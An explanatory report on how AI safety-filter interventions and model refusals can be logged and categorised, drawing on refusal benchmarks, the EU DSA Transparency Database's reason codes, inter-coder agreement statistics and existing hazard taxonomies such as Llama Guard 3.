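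Entries marked `would_have_acted` don't belong in a count of interventions, because the user received the full output. They are still worth keeping, because a business can use them as a sample to estimate false positives before it enforces a rule, and an incident analyst can use them to see that a filter flagged an answer that the business then let through.

However, AISIX records `would_block` for checks that broke down as well as for matches. The broken checks carry a tag such as `custom_timeout`, and an analyst has to remove them before estimating how often the rule would block anything. Even when every rule is in monitoring mode, AISIX blocks a request it can't read at all, unless the deployer has chosen to let unchecked traffic through.

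### When a check fails

When a filter times out, the system has no verdict on the text. It must either hold the text back, which engineers call failing closed, or deliver it unchecked, which they call failing open. Redpanda fails closed with a 502 error for most providers. MuleSoft returns a 503 error by default but lets the deployer choose to fail open. Microsoft fails open and marks the reply with its `content_filter_error` code. AWS lets the deployer continue without the rule or send the conversation to a safe scripted flow. If the log omits the cause, that transfer would look like a response to something the user wrote.

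When AISIX refuses a request because a check failed to complete, it labels the request `blocked`, just as it does when a request breaks a rule. Only a separate `error_type` field distinguishes the two. The distinction matters more since version 0.11.0, which changed the default from failing open to failing closed for deployers whose configuration file doesn't specify either. After they upgrade, an outage at a filter company would cause a surge in blocks even if users' requests hadn't changed.

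Mend, a security software company, handles failed checks better. When a check fails, its software sets `execution_failed` to true and `enforcement_triggered` to false, because Mend doesn't count an execution error as a safety violation. A decision record could make the same distinction with a field for the check's result, set to "no match", "match", "failed" or "not run". The action code would record what the system did next, which after a failure might be `block_before_output` or nothing.

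The record needs a "not run" value because an empty field can look like a pass. AISIX doesn't screen files that users upload through its file service, and its log entries for those uploads don't show that the files weren't screened. Each check also needs its own result, rather than one result for the whole request. For example, an input filter can time out and let a prompt through, and an output filter can then block the answer. AISIX would correctly record that request as both bypassed and blocked.

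### Refusals and partial answers without a code

None of these fields records a refusal that the model writes itself. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. The models complied fully with 17% of the requests and partly with 4%. Only 2% of the requests ended in an error from a safety filter, so a search for errors would have missed nearly all the refusals.

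Li and colleagues code a response by what it delivers, because a model may say it is refusing and then answer anyway, or say it will answer and then refuse. Two people who coded 100 responses this way agreed on the action every time, and an AI judge matched their label on 95. All the prompts were harmful, though, and coders would probably agree less often about cautious answers to ordinary questions.

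Training can also make answers less specific without any refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, which trains the model to choose between a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In a later stage of training, the reward for each response is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both scored from 0 to 1.

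Some invented scores show why this favours general answers. A detailed reply to a risky question might score 1 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A flat refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A general answer that scored 0.6 and 1 would get a reward of 0.6, so the model would learn to prefer it.

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the electrical specifications to ignite a firework. The older o3 model supplied the calculations. GPT-5 declined to give specific figures, pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

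No filter acted on GPT-5's answer, and the system had no fuller draft to withhold, so the answer wasn't strictly an output intervention and an action code would be wrong. An auditor might still want to know how often the model answers this way, since a provider that replaced its filters with this kind of training would report fewer blocks while its users got no more detail than before.

### RefusalBench's five levels

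In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) offer one way to code such answers afterwards. They sent 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models, five times each. In the main test, three AI judges rated every response on a five-level scale, and each response received the label that most judges chose.

| Level | The response | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Does the task without hedging or restrictions | 52.8% |
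| Partial compliance | Does the task but leaves out substantial parts, with explicit caveats | 15.8% |
| Indirect refusal | Deflects, or answers a changed or narrower task | 1.1% |
| Direct refusal | Declines openly or explains why it won't engage | 29.1% |
| Non-responsive | Is off topic, cut off or empty for reasons unrelated to safety policy | 1.3% |

A count of refusals would miss many responses between refusal and full compliance. On the riskiest prompts, which concerned toxins and the most dangerous pathogens, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17% of the time, directly or indirectly, and complied only partly 64% of the time. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of these prompts and gave partial help on at least a tenth of them.

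Any total still depends on which levels count as refusals, and *RefusalBench* defines its headline figure inconsistently. One passage combines direct refusals with non-responsive answers, and another combines direct and indirect refusals. The difference is tiny for all the models together, but for GPT-5.4 Mini on the riskiest prompts, the rate is 31.0% under one definition and 42.1% under the other. Publishing the share of responses at each of the five levels avoids the problem.

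The ladder also has no clear place for a complete answer with a disclaimer, because compliance excludes hedging and partial compliance requires an omission. Weidener and colleagues treat a full protocol with a disclaimer as partial compliance. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, would call it a "partial refusal". Under Li and colleagues' definitions, it is full compliance. Coders would do better to record completeness and disclaimers separately.

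The judges agreed well overall, with an average score of 0.887 on a scale where 1 is perfect. All three gave different labels to only 257 of the 12,684 responses (2%), but some of these disputes may well have been about whether the model refused at all. Weidener and colleagues conclude that they were about the type of refusal instead, because 256 of the final labels came from the bottom three levels. But any three different labels on a five-level ladder must include at least one of the bottom three, and the study broke ties in favour of the most restrictive label, so the final labels don't show what the disputes were about.

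The larger problem is that much of what happened isn't in the text, so better judges would not solve it. *RefusalBench* counts both filter-blocked responses and refusals written by the models as direct refusals, so its ladder can't separate the two. It also can't establish whether a refusal was justified, because that would take an expert's view of each prompt. Partial compliance ranges from a full synthesis protocol with a disclaimer to a harmless change of subject, so the label is a poor guide to how dangerous a response is. Delays, masked prompts and changes of model may leave no trace in the final answer.

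The judges can also fail without warning. In a follow-up test with a different panel, one judge labelled 58% of the responses non-responsive, and a manual check showed that these were long technical answers.

### Coding the laboratory's case

The veterinary laboratory's interrupted answer needs two action codes. The third row of the table covers the case where, ten minutes later, the technician then asks how to label the tubes.

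| Event | Action code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The filter interrupts the answer about storing samples | `stop_midway` | The last words delivered, and the first model's token count |
| The substitute finishes it | `reroute` | Both models' names, and the fact that the substitute received the unfinished text |
| The substitute answers the question about labels | `reroute` | Both models' names, and the identifier of the first refusal |

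If the substitute's advice on storage were vague, there would be no further action to record. A coder could later classify the answer as partial compliance, but that label should go in a separate field, with the coder's identity and the version of the ladder. If the label were in the action field, a later reader could mistake one coder's opinion of the text for a record of something the system did.

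## What the EU's moderation database shows about reason categories

Outsiders can study how well reason codes work over millions of decisions in content moderation, but not in AI, because AI providers don't publish their intervention logs. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain each restriction in a *statement of reasons* and to send a copy to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026, the Commission counted 3.80 billion statements from the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day, from 367 active platforms. The platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

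The most frequent category was a residual one, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". The two main explanations are that the list of categories fits platforms' rules badly and that platforms choose vague codes to save effort or avoid scrutiny. The Commission could address the first problem by redrawing the list, but a better list alone wouldn't help much with the second.

### From Article 17 to database fields

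Article 17 of the DSA applies to hosting services, which store material for their users. When a hosting service restricts a user's content or account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms, it must give the user a statement of reasons that is "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". Article 24(5) requires online platforms, the hosting services that also spread users' material to the public, to remove any personal data from these statements and submit them to the database. The largest platforms began doing so in September 2023, and the requirement was extended to other platforms in February 2024.

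Suppose a video platform's filter finds and removes an advertisement that offers e-cigarettes to teenagers. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) lists the minimum that Article 17 requires the platform to report. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, a technical guide for platforms, describes the fields. The entries in the last column are invented.

| Article 17 requires | Database field | Entry for the video |
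|---|---|---|
| The restriction | At least one of four fields: visibility, payments, service, account | Removal of content |
| Where it applies and for how long | Countries; end date, blank if indefinite | All EU countries; blank |
| The facts, and whether someone reported the content | Free text of up to 5,000 characters; one of four sources | "Advertisement for e-cigarettes aimed at teenagers"; own initiative |
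| Any use of automation | Detection: yes or no. Decision: fully, partially or not automated | Yes; fully |
| The ground | Illegal, or incompatible with the terms | Incompatible with the terms |
| The rule and why it applies | Free text of up to 500 and 2,000 characters | The clause on tobacco, with an explanation |
| How to seek redress | None | None |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database omits information about redress because it matters only to the person who receives the statement. The database also omits the moderated content, so a reader could not watch the video to check the rest of this entry.

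Every statement must have exactly one main category from a fixed list of 16. This requirement comes from the Commission's schema, not from Article 17. Platforms may also add other categories and choose from about 70 keywords.

The e-cigarette video fits at least three categories: "Protection of minors", "Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products", and "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which has a keyword for goods that the platform doesn't permit. A platform could record all three by using the optional fields. If it fills in only the required fields, it records just one.

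### The July 2025 revision

The Commission changed the list on 1 July 2025 to match new templates for platforms' transparency reports. The old list had 14 categories. The Commission added four, including "Consumer information infringements" and "Cyber violence", and dropped "Non-consensual behaviour" and "Pornography or sexualized content". It also renamed "Scope of platform service" as "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

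The renaming widened the category. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) describes "Scope of platform service" as covering content that a platform doesn't want to host, such as nudity, goods it doesn't allow, or posts that don't meet its age or language requirements. The category already covered varied content, but its old name suggested a limit, while the new one fits any breach of a platform's rules.

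Legal pornography may now belong in the residual category too. The Commission's table of old and new values gives no replacement for the pornography category, and GlobalConnect's DSA report, *Data services act SE* (2026), lists "Adult sexual material" as a keyword under "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". A platform that removed the same kind of picture in June and August 2025 might therefore have reported it under a named category in June and the residual category in August. The change to the list alone would make the platform look less forthcoming on a chart.

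This could affect many statements, because pornography was the most common category for both Pinterest and X in the database's first 100 days. Anyone comparing residual shares from before and after the revision would first have to move the old pornography statements into the residual category, using a crosswalk (a table that maps the values of one list to those of the other).

Researchers have little time to make that comparison. The Commission keeps each daily file of statements available for download for 540 days, then moves it to its own storage. Unless it changes this policy, the last files from before the revision will leave the public download page in late December 2026. Summary statistics will stay on the database's dashboard for five years, but researchers can't use them to recode individual statements.

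### What the 99.8% figure measures

Kaushal and colleagues analysed 131 million statements that very large platforms submitted between 19 and 28 November 2023. Platforms relied on their own terms in 99.8% of them and on the law in 0.2%. The database records this ground in a separate field from the category, so the percentages don't show how often platforms chose a residual category.

A platform can rely on its terms and still choose a specific category. In the first 100 days, Pinterest gave its terms as the ground for more than 99% of its statements but used the pornography category more than any other. The ground and category fields are easy to confuse. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) describes the figure correctly in its introduction but later says that over 99.8% of statements cite the residual category.

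The Commission's ranking is better evidence about the residual category, but it doesn't include percentages, so the most frequent of the 16 categories could in theory account for as little as 6.25% of statements.

The 99.8% figure is also an unreliable measure of how much moderation is unrelated to the law. Almost 8% of the statements that Amazon attributed to its terms cited German laws on packaging or electronic waste. Conversely, the most common entry in X's field for legal grounds was "NsfwAdultContent", which looks like an internal tag.

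*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that LinkedIn and Pinterest have a policy of reporting content that breaks both the law and their terms as a breach of their terms. The schema has an optional yes-or-no field for such cases, but of the eight platforms studied, only Snapchat used it systematically, marking 28.9% of its terms-based actions as also involving illegal content. The ground field therefore records which ground the platform chose to cite, so a low count of legal grounds doesn't show that little of the content was illegal.

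### What platforms leave out

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci studied all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted between 25 September 2023 and 2 January 2024. Only Pinterest and X named an additional category, and they did so in fewer than 0.04% of their statements. Half the platforms used no keywords.

| Platform | Statements with a keyword | Main keywords |
|---|---|---|
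| X | 100% | Adult sexual material (49% of statements), other (43%) |
| Pinterest | About 88% | Adult sexual material |
| YouTube | About 83% | Other, in every case |
| Snapchat | 11% | Sexual abuse material |
| Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok | 0% | None |

YouTube would score well if platforms were measured only on how often they fill in the keyword field, but its keywords contain no information. YouTube explained that it had not finished mapping its own rules to the list.

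Platforms are hard to compare without informative keywords. The most common category was "Scope of platform service" on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, and pornography on Pinterest and X. The first five platforms may have removed different material from Pinterest and X, or they may have removed much the same material and reported it as nudity, which was part of "Scope of platform service". Trujillo and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell which from the statements.

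Kaushal and colleagues found that platforms mostly used templates in the free-text fields, where they could have filled this gap. Google Shopping, which submitted more than half of the statements in the sample, used a single standard text for the facts of the case in 99.5% of its statements. TikTok usually wrote that the decision followed an investigation on its own initiative, which the source field already records. Facebook and Instagram wrote only that the item violated the terms of use, with one standard sentence for content and another for accounts.

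AliExpress wrote specific explanations for about 173,000 statements on illegal content, which shows that a platform can give more detail at scale. Most of the explanations were in Chinese, though, which would not help many European users.

*Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) assessed the database against its legal objectives, which include public scrutiny of moderation decisions. According to Ranucci and colleagues, the study found that nearly half of the platforms gave no meaningful information beyond the required minimum.

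It is disputed whether that minimum satisfies the law. The German campaign group GFF argues in its *Complaint DSA TikTok* that a standard reply with only a general reference to the terms of service does not satisfy Article 17. Kaushal and colleagues raised the same question about template texts but did not answer it.

Making a field mandatory gets platforms to fill it in. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million statements from the same eight platforms, submitted between 25 September 2023 and 25 January 2024, and found that platforms acted faster when they relied more on automation. Every statement has to list the countries where the restriction applies, so the paper could also show that 99% of decisions covered the whole EU or the wider European Economic Area. Papaevangelou and Votta had hoped to compare languages too, but the language field is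 optional and none of the eight platforms had used it.

Platforms can fill in a mandatory field incorrectly. X marked every decision as manual, although its own transparency report described automated enforcement. X also reported acting on all the moderated content on the day users created it, which Trujillo and colleagues considered implausible without automation.

Even a large number of statements can leave an important question unanswered if they are vague. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024 to see whether platforms had changed their moderation around that June's European Parliament elections. The number of statements from TikTok jumped on 10 May because it suspended many accounts for using the service in unintended ways. The statements were too generic to show what had prompted the suspensions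 or whether they were related to the elections. Overall, the study found no meaningful change around the vote, but it could not determine whether platforms had kept their moderation the same or the structure of the database had hidden the changes.

### Missing statements after the revision

The database may contain only a fraction of some platforms' decisions, a more basic problem that the revision did not fix. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci compared 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the same eight platforms' transparency reports, which followed a common template for the first time. The two counts should in principle match. The table covers actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms.

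| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the transparency report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

Different ways of counting might explain some of the gaps, and the data don't show which count is more accurate. But if YouTube's report is right, the database has a statement for fewer than 1% of these actions. A chart of YouTube's categories could then be badly misleading even if every statement had the correct code.

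Trujillo and colleagues conclude that the revision made the reports more uniform in structure but did not get platforms to use the same terms in the same way. Platforms still differed, for example, over what counts as automated moderation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated.

### Matching the categories to platforms' rules

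Ranucci and colleagues asked whether the list's categories fit the rules that platforms write, regardless of what platforms later report. In July 2026, they collected the terms and conditions of 31 very large platforms and search engines and kept 447 policy documents in English. They split these at their headings into passages of up to 8,000 characters. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then compared each passage with every category, using the official keywords and 20 worked examples, and had to support each match with a quotation.

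The study used 17 categories. Fourteen name a type of harmful or illegal content, and three are residual. The Commission's technical guide has 16. The study's extra category, "Not captured by any high-level category", made almost no difference because it received only 31 matches.

The model assigned 6,225 category labels in all. "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" accounted for 1,330 of them (21.4%), more than any named category, and was the only category to appear for all 31 services. It often appeared alongside a named category, including 352 times with scams and 313 times with intellectual property, although a true residual category should be used only when no named category fits.

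The 21.4% is a share of the matches between categories and passages in policy documents, not an estimate of how often platforms choose the residual category in moderation decisions.

The named categories suited some services much better than others. The next table shows selected categories as a percentage of each group's matches with named categories.

| Services | Unsafe or prohibited products | Consumer information | Protection of minors | Civic discourse or elections |
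|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's services | 8.8 | 4.0 | 13.3 | 15.6 |
| Other social media | 15.8 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 4.8 |
| Online shops | 20.5 | 15.2 | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Search and technology | 7.2 | 8.1 | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| Adult sites | 0.4 | 0.7 | 25.6 | 0.0 |
| Booking.com and Wikipedia | 0.8 | 28.7 | 10.9 | 0.0 |

The study's abstract and text give different percentages for some of these, such as 17.5% for unsafe products at online shops. The figures above are safer to quote because they agree with the study's total count for each category. Wikipedia is the extreme case, since its nine documents matched only two of the 14 named categories.

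The classifier was not accurate enough to support precise conclusions. One of the study's authors, who has no formal legal training, checked 75 passages without seeing the model's labels. For the named categories, the annotator agreed with about three in ten of the model's matches (a precision of 0.298), and the model missed more than half of the matches the annotator made. For the main residual category, precision was 0.12. If these rates held for the whole collection, the residual category's share of the correct matches would be about 10% instead of 21.4%. This is only a rough illustration, because the sample wasn't designed to represent the collection.

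The length of the passages is another weakness. A passage of 8,000 characters has more than a thousand words and can easily contain a rule about scams followed by one about copyright, so two categories that often share a passage don't necessarily overlap in meaning.

Ranucci and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and put more weight on the published list, which anyone can check without a classifier. The keywords for the residual category include age-specific restrictions and goods that the platform doesn't permit, which overlap with the categories for minors and for prohibited products. Every breach of a specific rule in a platform's terms is also a breach of the terms, so when a platform has to choose between the named category and the residual one, both are accurate.

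They argue that the list provides no rule for making that choice. The word "other" suggests trying the named categories first, but the keywords can lead moderators straight to the residual category. A moderator who looked up the e-cigarette advertisement would find "Goods/services not permitted to be offered on the platform" there and could reasonably stop looking.

The list also has gaps. The 14 named categories all concern harmful or illegal content, but a platform's terms also cover matters such as how sellers verify their identity or who may open an account. A platform that removes a shop for incomplete paperwork may have no suitable category except the residual one. Anthropic's `frontier_llm` refusals would have the same problem.

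Ranucci and colleagues therefore propose a separate mandatory field for the kind of rule, with values such as harm-based, commercial, procedural or eligibility-based. They would also supplement a common core of values with ones for particular types of service, make more of the optional fields mandatory and distinguish the keywords more clearly. They present these as ideas to test, and their study doesn't show that the changes would make platforms report more precisely.

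### Schema design or provider reluctance

Ranucci and colleagues cite their classifier's results as evidence that the schema partly causes catch-all reporting. The classifier assigned the residual category more often than any other, even though it had no legal risk or compliance costs to avoid. But the human annotator had no such incentives either, and chose a named category in most of the cases where the two disagreed about the residual one. The classifier may have overused a label that is true of almost any rule.

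Every statement must also give the type of content, such as text, image or video, and this list has its own "other" value. In the second half of 2025, Facebook and Instagram used "other" for more than 75% of their statements and described all of these items as accounts. They had to use "other" because the schema has no value for an account. Pinterest used "other" for all of its statements and described 99.7% of the items as a "Pin", its name for a post. It could have been more specific, because a Pin can be an image or a video, the list has values for both, and the field accepts more than one value.

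It is also hard to blame the list of categories for the templates, because a platform with no suitable category can still name the rule and describe the problem in the free-text fields. Many platforms didn't. The schema is similarly hard to blame for how platforms used the optional fields, since all eight social media platforms had the same schema but used it very differently. Snapchat, for example, can mark content as both illegal and against its terms, so the field for this works.

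"Reluctance" may be an unfair word for some of this. YouTube said its mapping was unfinished, and platforms had only a few months to adapt after the Commission consulted them on a draft schema in mid-2023. Writing a specific explanation for each of several million decisions is also expensive. Ranucci and colleagues suggest a more calculated motive, that a platform worried about enforcement may find a broad category safer. We can't tell from the statements alone which of these applies. But the rushed start has become a weaker excuse over time. Pinterest gave "other" as the content type for all its statements in the first 100 days and was still doing so two years later.

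Both studies by Trujillo and colleagues recommend making more fields mandatory. That would probably help with language, a simple fact that platforms often already know. It might help much less with keywords, because a platform could enter "other" every time, as YouTube did.

Current evidence suggests that the schema causes some of the reporting under the catch-all category, especially for decisions about accounts and for rules that don't concern a harm, while platforms' own choices cause most of the empty optional fields and repetitive free text. The evidence doesn't yet show how much each contributes to the catch-all category's place at the top of the Commission's ranking.

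A fairly simple experiment could test why platforms use the residual category. Researchers would take a sample of decisions reported under it, obtain the content and the platform's rule, and ask several trained coders to classify each case without seeing the platform's choice. If the coders also chose the residual category, the list of categories would be the problem. If they agreed on a named category, the platform could have used it too. If they disagreed with one another, the categories would need clearer definitions before anyone could fairly blame the platforms. The database doesn't contain the content, so the researchers would have to request it under Article 40 of the DSA, which lets approved researchers request data from platforms.

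## Building a category list that coders apply consistently

A category list is only useful for counting if different coders put the same event in the same category. The coder may be a person reading logged answers, an AI model labelling them in bulk, or a programmer who decides once which code a filter will return. Definitions that seem clear to the person who wrote them often confuse other people, so a provider should test a draft list on real events before relying on it.

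### Measuring agreement

The obvious test is to have two coders label the same events separately and count the matches. But coders also match by luck, especially when a list has few values or one value dominates. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of events on which the coders agreed. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random but in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

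Suppose two coders sort blocks into "harm" and "commercial rule", and each uses both labels half the time. They would agree on 50% of events by chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). If they agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Now suppose each coder puts 90 of 100 events under a residual category and they agree on 88:

| | Coder B: residual | Coder B: named category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
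| Coder A: residual | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Coder A: named category | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. Raw agreement is higher than in the first case, but the coding is much worse. Of the 16 events in which at least one coder saw a named category, both did in only 4.

In real data, too, kappa can be low despite high agreement when a feature is rare. Li and colleagues had an AI judge label features of 77 refusals, then compared its labels with people's. The judge agreed with people 96.1% of the time on each of two features, an offer to switch topic and an explanatory preface. Kappa was 0.917 for the offer but only 0.552 for the preface, which was rare. A second AI judge missed both prefaces that people had found and reported one that they hadn't. Those three disagreements put its kappa for the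 preface just below zero.

Kappa can also be undefined. Neither human coder found a hedge in the 77 refusals, so chance agreement was 100% and the formula divided zero by zero. A provider should therefore publish the raw agreement and the frequency of each label alongside kappa. It should report all three for every category, because a good average can hide a category that coders don't understand.

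Studies with more than two coders often use Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale. Weidener and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.667 as the recommended minimum for even tentative conclusions.

### One category or several

In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) concluded that someone can almost always construct a request that falls into several categories, however the list divides them. They had tried to write a list that gave each refusal exactly one category, which would be simplest, but gave up. Their 16 categories fall into two branches: things a model should not do (such as revealing private information) and things it cannot do (such as answering a question that lacks essential context). Both branches apply when a user asks a text-only model for a pornographic picture.

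In the main dataset of 8,650 refusals, 72.4% had one label and 25.5% had two. The true overlap between categories may be larger, because GPT-4o suggested a category for each refusal and the annotators only checked and adjusted it. A provider whose software suggests codes to its reviewers should expect them to under-record overlap in the same way.

Four annotators then labelled 501 of the refusals without seeing the suggestions or one another's labels. All four chose the same single category in 27% of cases, and in 10.2% they used four or more different categories between them. Each annotator's agreement with the majority was moderate, with an alpha between 0.50 and 0.61. The test was hard because the sample favoured unusual refusals and many responses gave no clear reason, so the annotators had to guess one from the request. Coders who could see which filter had acted would probably do better.

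A record should have room for several categories, but one has to be marked as primary so that the category totals add up to the number of events. Asking an AI model to list every category that applies doesn't work well. When von Recum and colleagues tried it, the models usually gave one category and occasionally a long, implausible list. A separate yes-or-no question for each category would probably give better results.

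### A rule of precedence

Coders also need a rule for choosing the primary category. Li and colleagues used two mechanical rules. When a classifier assigned several hazard categories to a prompt, they kept the one with the highest confidence. When a refusal contained several reasons, they kept the one closest to the words of refusal, such as "I can't help with that".

Both rules are easy to repeat, but neither suits an intervention log. A classifier's confidence may shift whenever the provider retrains it, so identical events could change category overnight. The position of a phrase in a sentence has little to do with why a system acted. A better rule would follow the decision itself:

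1. Use the category of the rule that triggered the intervention.
2. If several rules did, use the one that called for the strongest action.
3. If they called for the same action, prefer a narrow category to a broader one that contains it.
4. If there is still a tie, follow a fixed, published order, with the gravest harms first and commercial rules last.
5. List the other matching categories as secondary, and use a residual only when no named category applies.

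A request for malware to steal a clinic's patient records is a cyber case under step 2 if the cyber filter would block it and the privacy filter would only mask names. A sexualised picture of a child matches both sexual content and child sexual exploitation, and coders assign it to child sexual exploitation under step 3. A request for help training an AI model to design toxins might break both a biology rule and a rule against building competing models. If both rules call for a block, coders assign it to biology under step 4.

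Step 4 slightly overstates safety counts and understates commercial ones. The opposite order would be worse because it could make a dangerous request look like a business dispute. Anyone who disagrees with the order can use the secondary categories to count the events again.

Steps 1 and 2 depend on a log of every rule that matched. Some systems stop checking after the first match, so the primary category partly reflects the order in which the filters run. The provider should publish that order too.

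### Harms, rules and layers

Sorting events by the harm at issue is better than sorting them by the rule the provider relied on, because a clause number means nothing at another company and may change when lawyers revise the policy. "Illegal" is also a poor category, because laws differ between countries. The Legal Compliance category of von Recum and colleagues would in theory contain all the applicable laws of each jurisdiction, so the same request could belong to it in one country but not in another. If the provider relied on a law, that law should go in the field for the ground.

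A list of harms alone would leave some interventions without a category, as happened with account rules in the EU's database. The list also needs a few named categories for other reasons, such as protecting the provider's business, limiting who is eligible to use the service, and enforcing the deployer's restrictions. Von Recum and colleagues' list covers deployer restrictions under "Chain of Command", a category for refusals that follow a developer's instructions.

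The list can also have layers. The researchers' list has the two branches at the top, the 16 categories below them, and 992 specific scenarios at the bottom. Nobody could apply 992 codes consistently, and the researchers used that level to generate artificial examples instead. Two layers would be enough for most providers. A regulator could compare the upper layer across companies and years, while engineers split and merged values in the lower layer as their filters changed. A coder who couldn't decide between two narrow values could choose the broad one above them instead of guessing.

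How narrow the categories in the lower layer should be depends on what coders can see. Von Recum and colleagues separate refusals about events after a model's training ended ("Knowledge Cutoff") from refusals about other facts missing from its training data ("Training Data Limits"). Annotators often confused the two, because telling them apart can require knowing what was in the training data, which companies mostly keep secret. The researchers suggest merging such categories for some uses.

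The "Information Hazards" category, by contrast, was so broad that annotators often added it to refusals of racist or sexist content because the model had mentioned psychological harm.

A provider should split a value only if coders can use the record to tell which of the new values applies, and if somebody would act differently depending on the result. Splitting `bio` into pathogens and toxins meets the second condition if different teams maintain the two filters. The provider can check the first condition by measuring agreement between coders with kappa. If kappa is 0.8 for the broad value but 0.4 for the narrow ones, the provider can keep the narrow codes for its engineers and publish only the broad one.

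Rare categories need separate treatment. Von Recum and colleagues found no refusals about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in the public datasets they searched, so their annotators couldn't test that category on real cases. A provider should still keep the category. It can test its coders on invented cases instead, and should say that it has done so.

### One list for every service

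A chatbot, an image generator and an agent that edits files fail in different ways. A separate category list for each would describe its failures well but make it impossible to compare failures across the three.

Mozilla.ai's *Taxonomy* shows what a single list involves. It supports any-guardrail, software that gives programmers one way to call many companies' filters, and it describes all of them with nine categories:

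- `prompt_injection`
- `content_safety`
- `toxicity`
- `pii` (personal data)
- `hallucination`
- `off_topic`
- `bias`
- `tool_use`
- `general_judge`, for filters that score text against the programmer's own criteria

Separate fields record the stage at which a filter runs and the form of its verdict, so the category doesn't have to convey either, unlike in Google's image codes.

The trade-off is less detail. `content_safety` covers violence, sexual material, self-harm, and dangerous or criminal content, so a regulator couldn't tell a suicide-related block from one about explosives. That is acceptable for the list's purpose, which is to help programmers choose a filter, but a decision record needs more detail.

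Most of the problem would go away if all the services shared the same broad categories and each added its own specific values under them. The picture service could add a value for recognisable faces under privacy, and the file-editing agent could add one for destructive commands. Each new value would belong to exactly one shared category, so the provider could still calculate totals across services. Ranucci and colleagues propose something similar for the EU's database, though nobody has yet tested it there.

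### Existing hazard lists

Few providers need to start from nothing. Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta released for screening prompts and answers, sorts unsafe text into 14 categories:

- Violent Crimes
- Non-Violent Crimes
- Sex-Related Crimes
- Child Sexual Exploitation
- Defamation
- Specialized Advice
- Privacy
- Intellectual Property
- Indiscriminate Weapons
- Hate
- Suicide & Self-Harm
- Sexual Content
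- Elections
- Code Interpreter Abuse

The 12 hazard categories in AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, match the first 12 on Meta's list, so a provider that adopts those names can map between the two lists with almost no extra work.

Both lists describe harmful content, and a provider's log contains much else. This is how Anthropic's codes would map to Meta's:

| Anthropic's value | Nearest Llama Guard 3 category |
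|---|---|
| `cyber` | Part of Non-Violent Crimes; Code Interpreter Abuse in some cases |
| `bio` | Indiscriminate Weapons |
| `frontier_llm` | None |
| `reasoning_extraction` | None |
| `general_harms` | Any of several |

The second row would give the veterinary laboratory's question about cattle samples an alarming label, "Indiscriminate Weapons". That name is reasonable in a benchmark of dangerous prompts, but a filter with a safety margin also blocks harmless prompts. A log should use a neutral subject, such as "biological agents", that remains accurate even if the block was a mistake.

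Llama Guard's list also has no residual category. Li and colleagues ran Llama Guard on 440 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for testing refusals, and it classified 353 as unsafe. The other 87 may include harmless prompts, harmful prompts that the 14 categories don't cover, and harmful prompts that the classifier missed. The label "safe" doesn't distinguish these cases.

China's list has a legal purpose. TC260-003, a technical document that the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of other people's rights, and failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services. Four of the five groups end with a catch-all category, such as "other" discrimination. The document was a precursor to a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in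 November 2025 and is now the text for providers to consult for exact requirements.

The 2024 document also includes two refusal tests. A provider needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Using both tests is sensible because a model that refused everything would pass the first.

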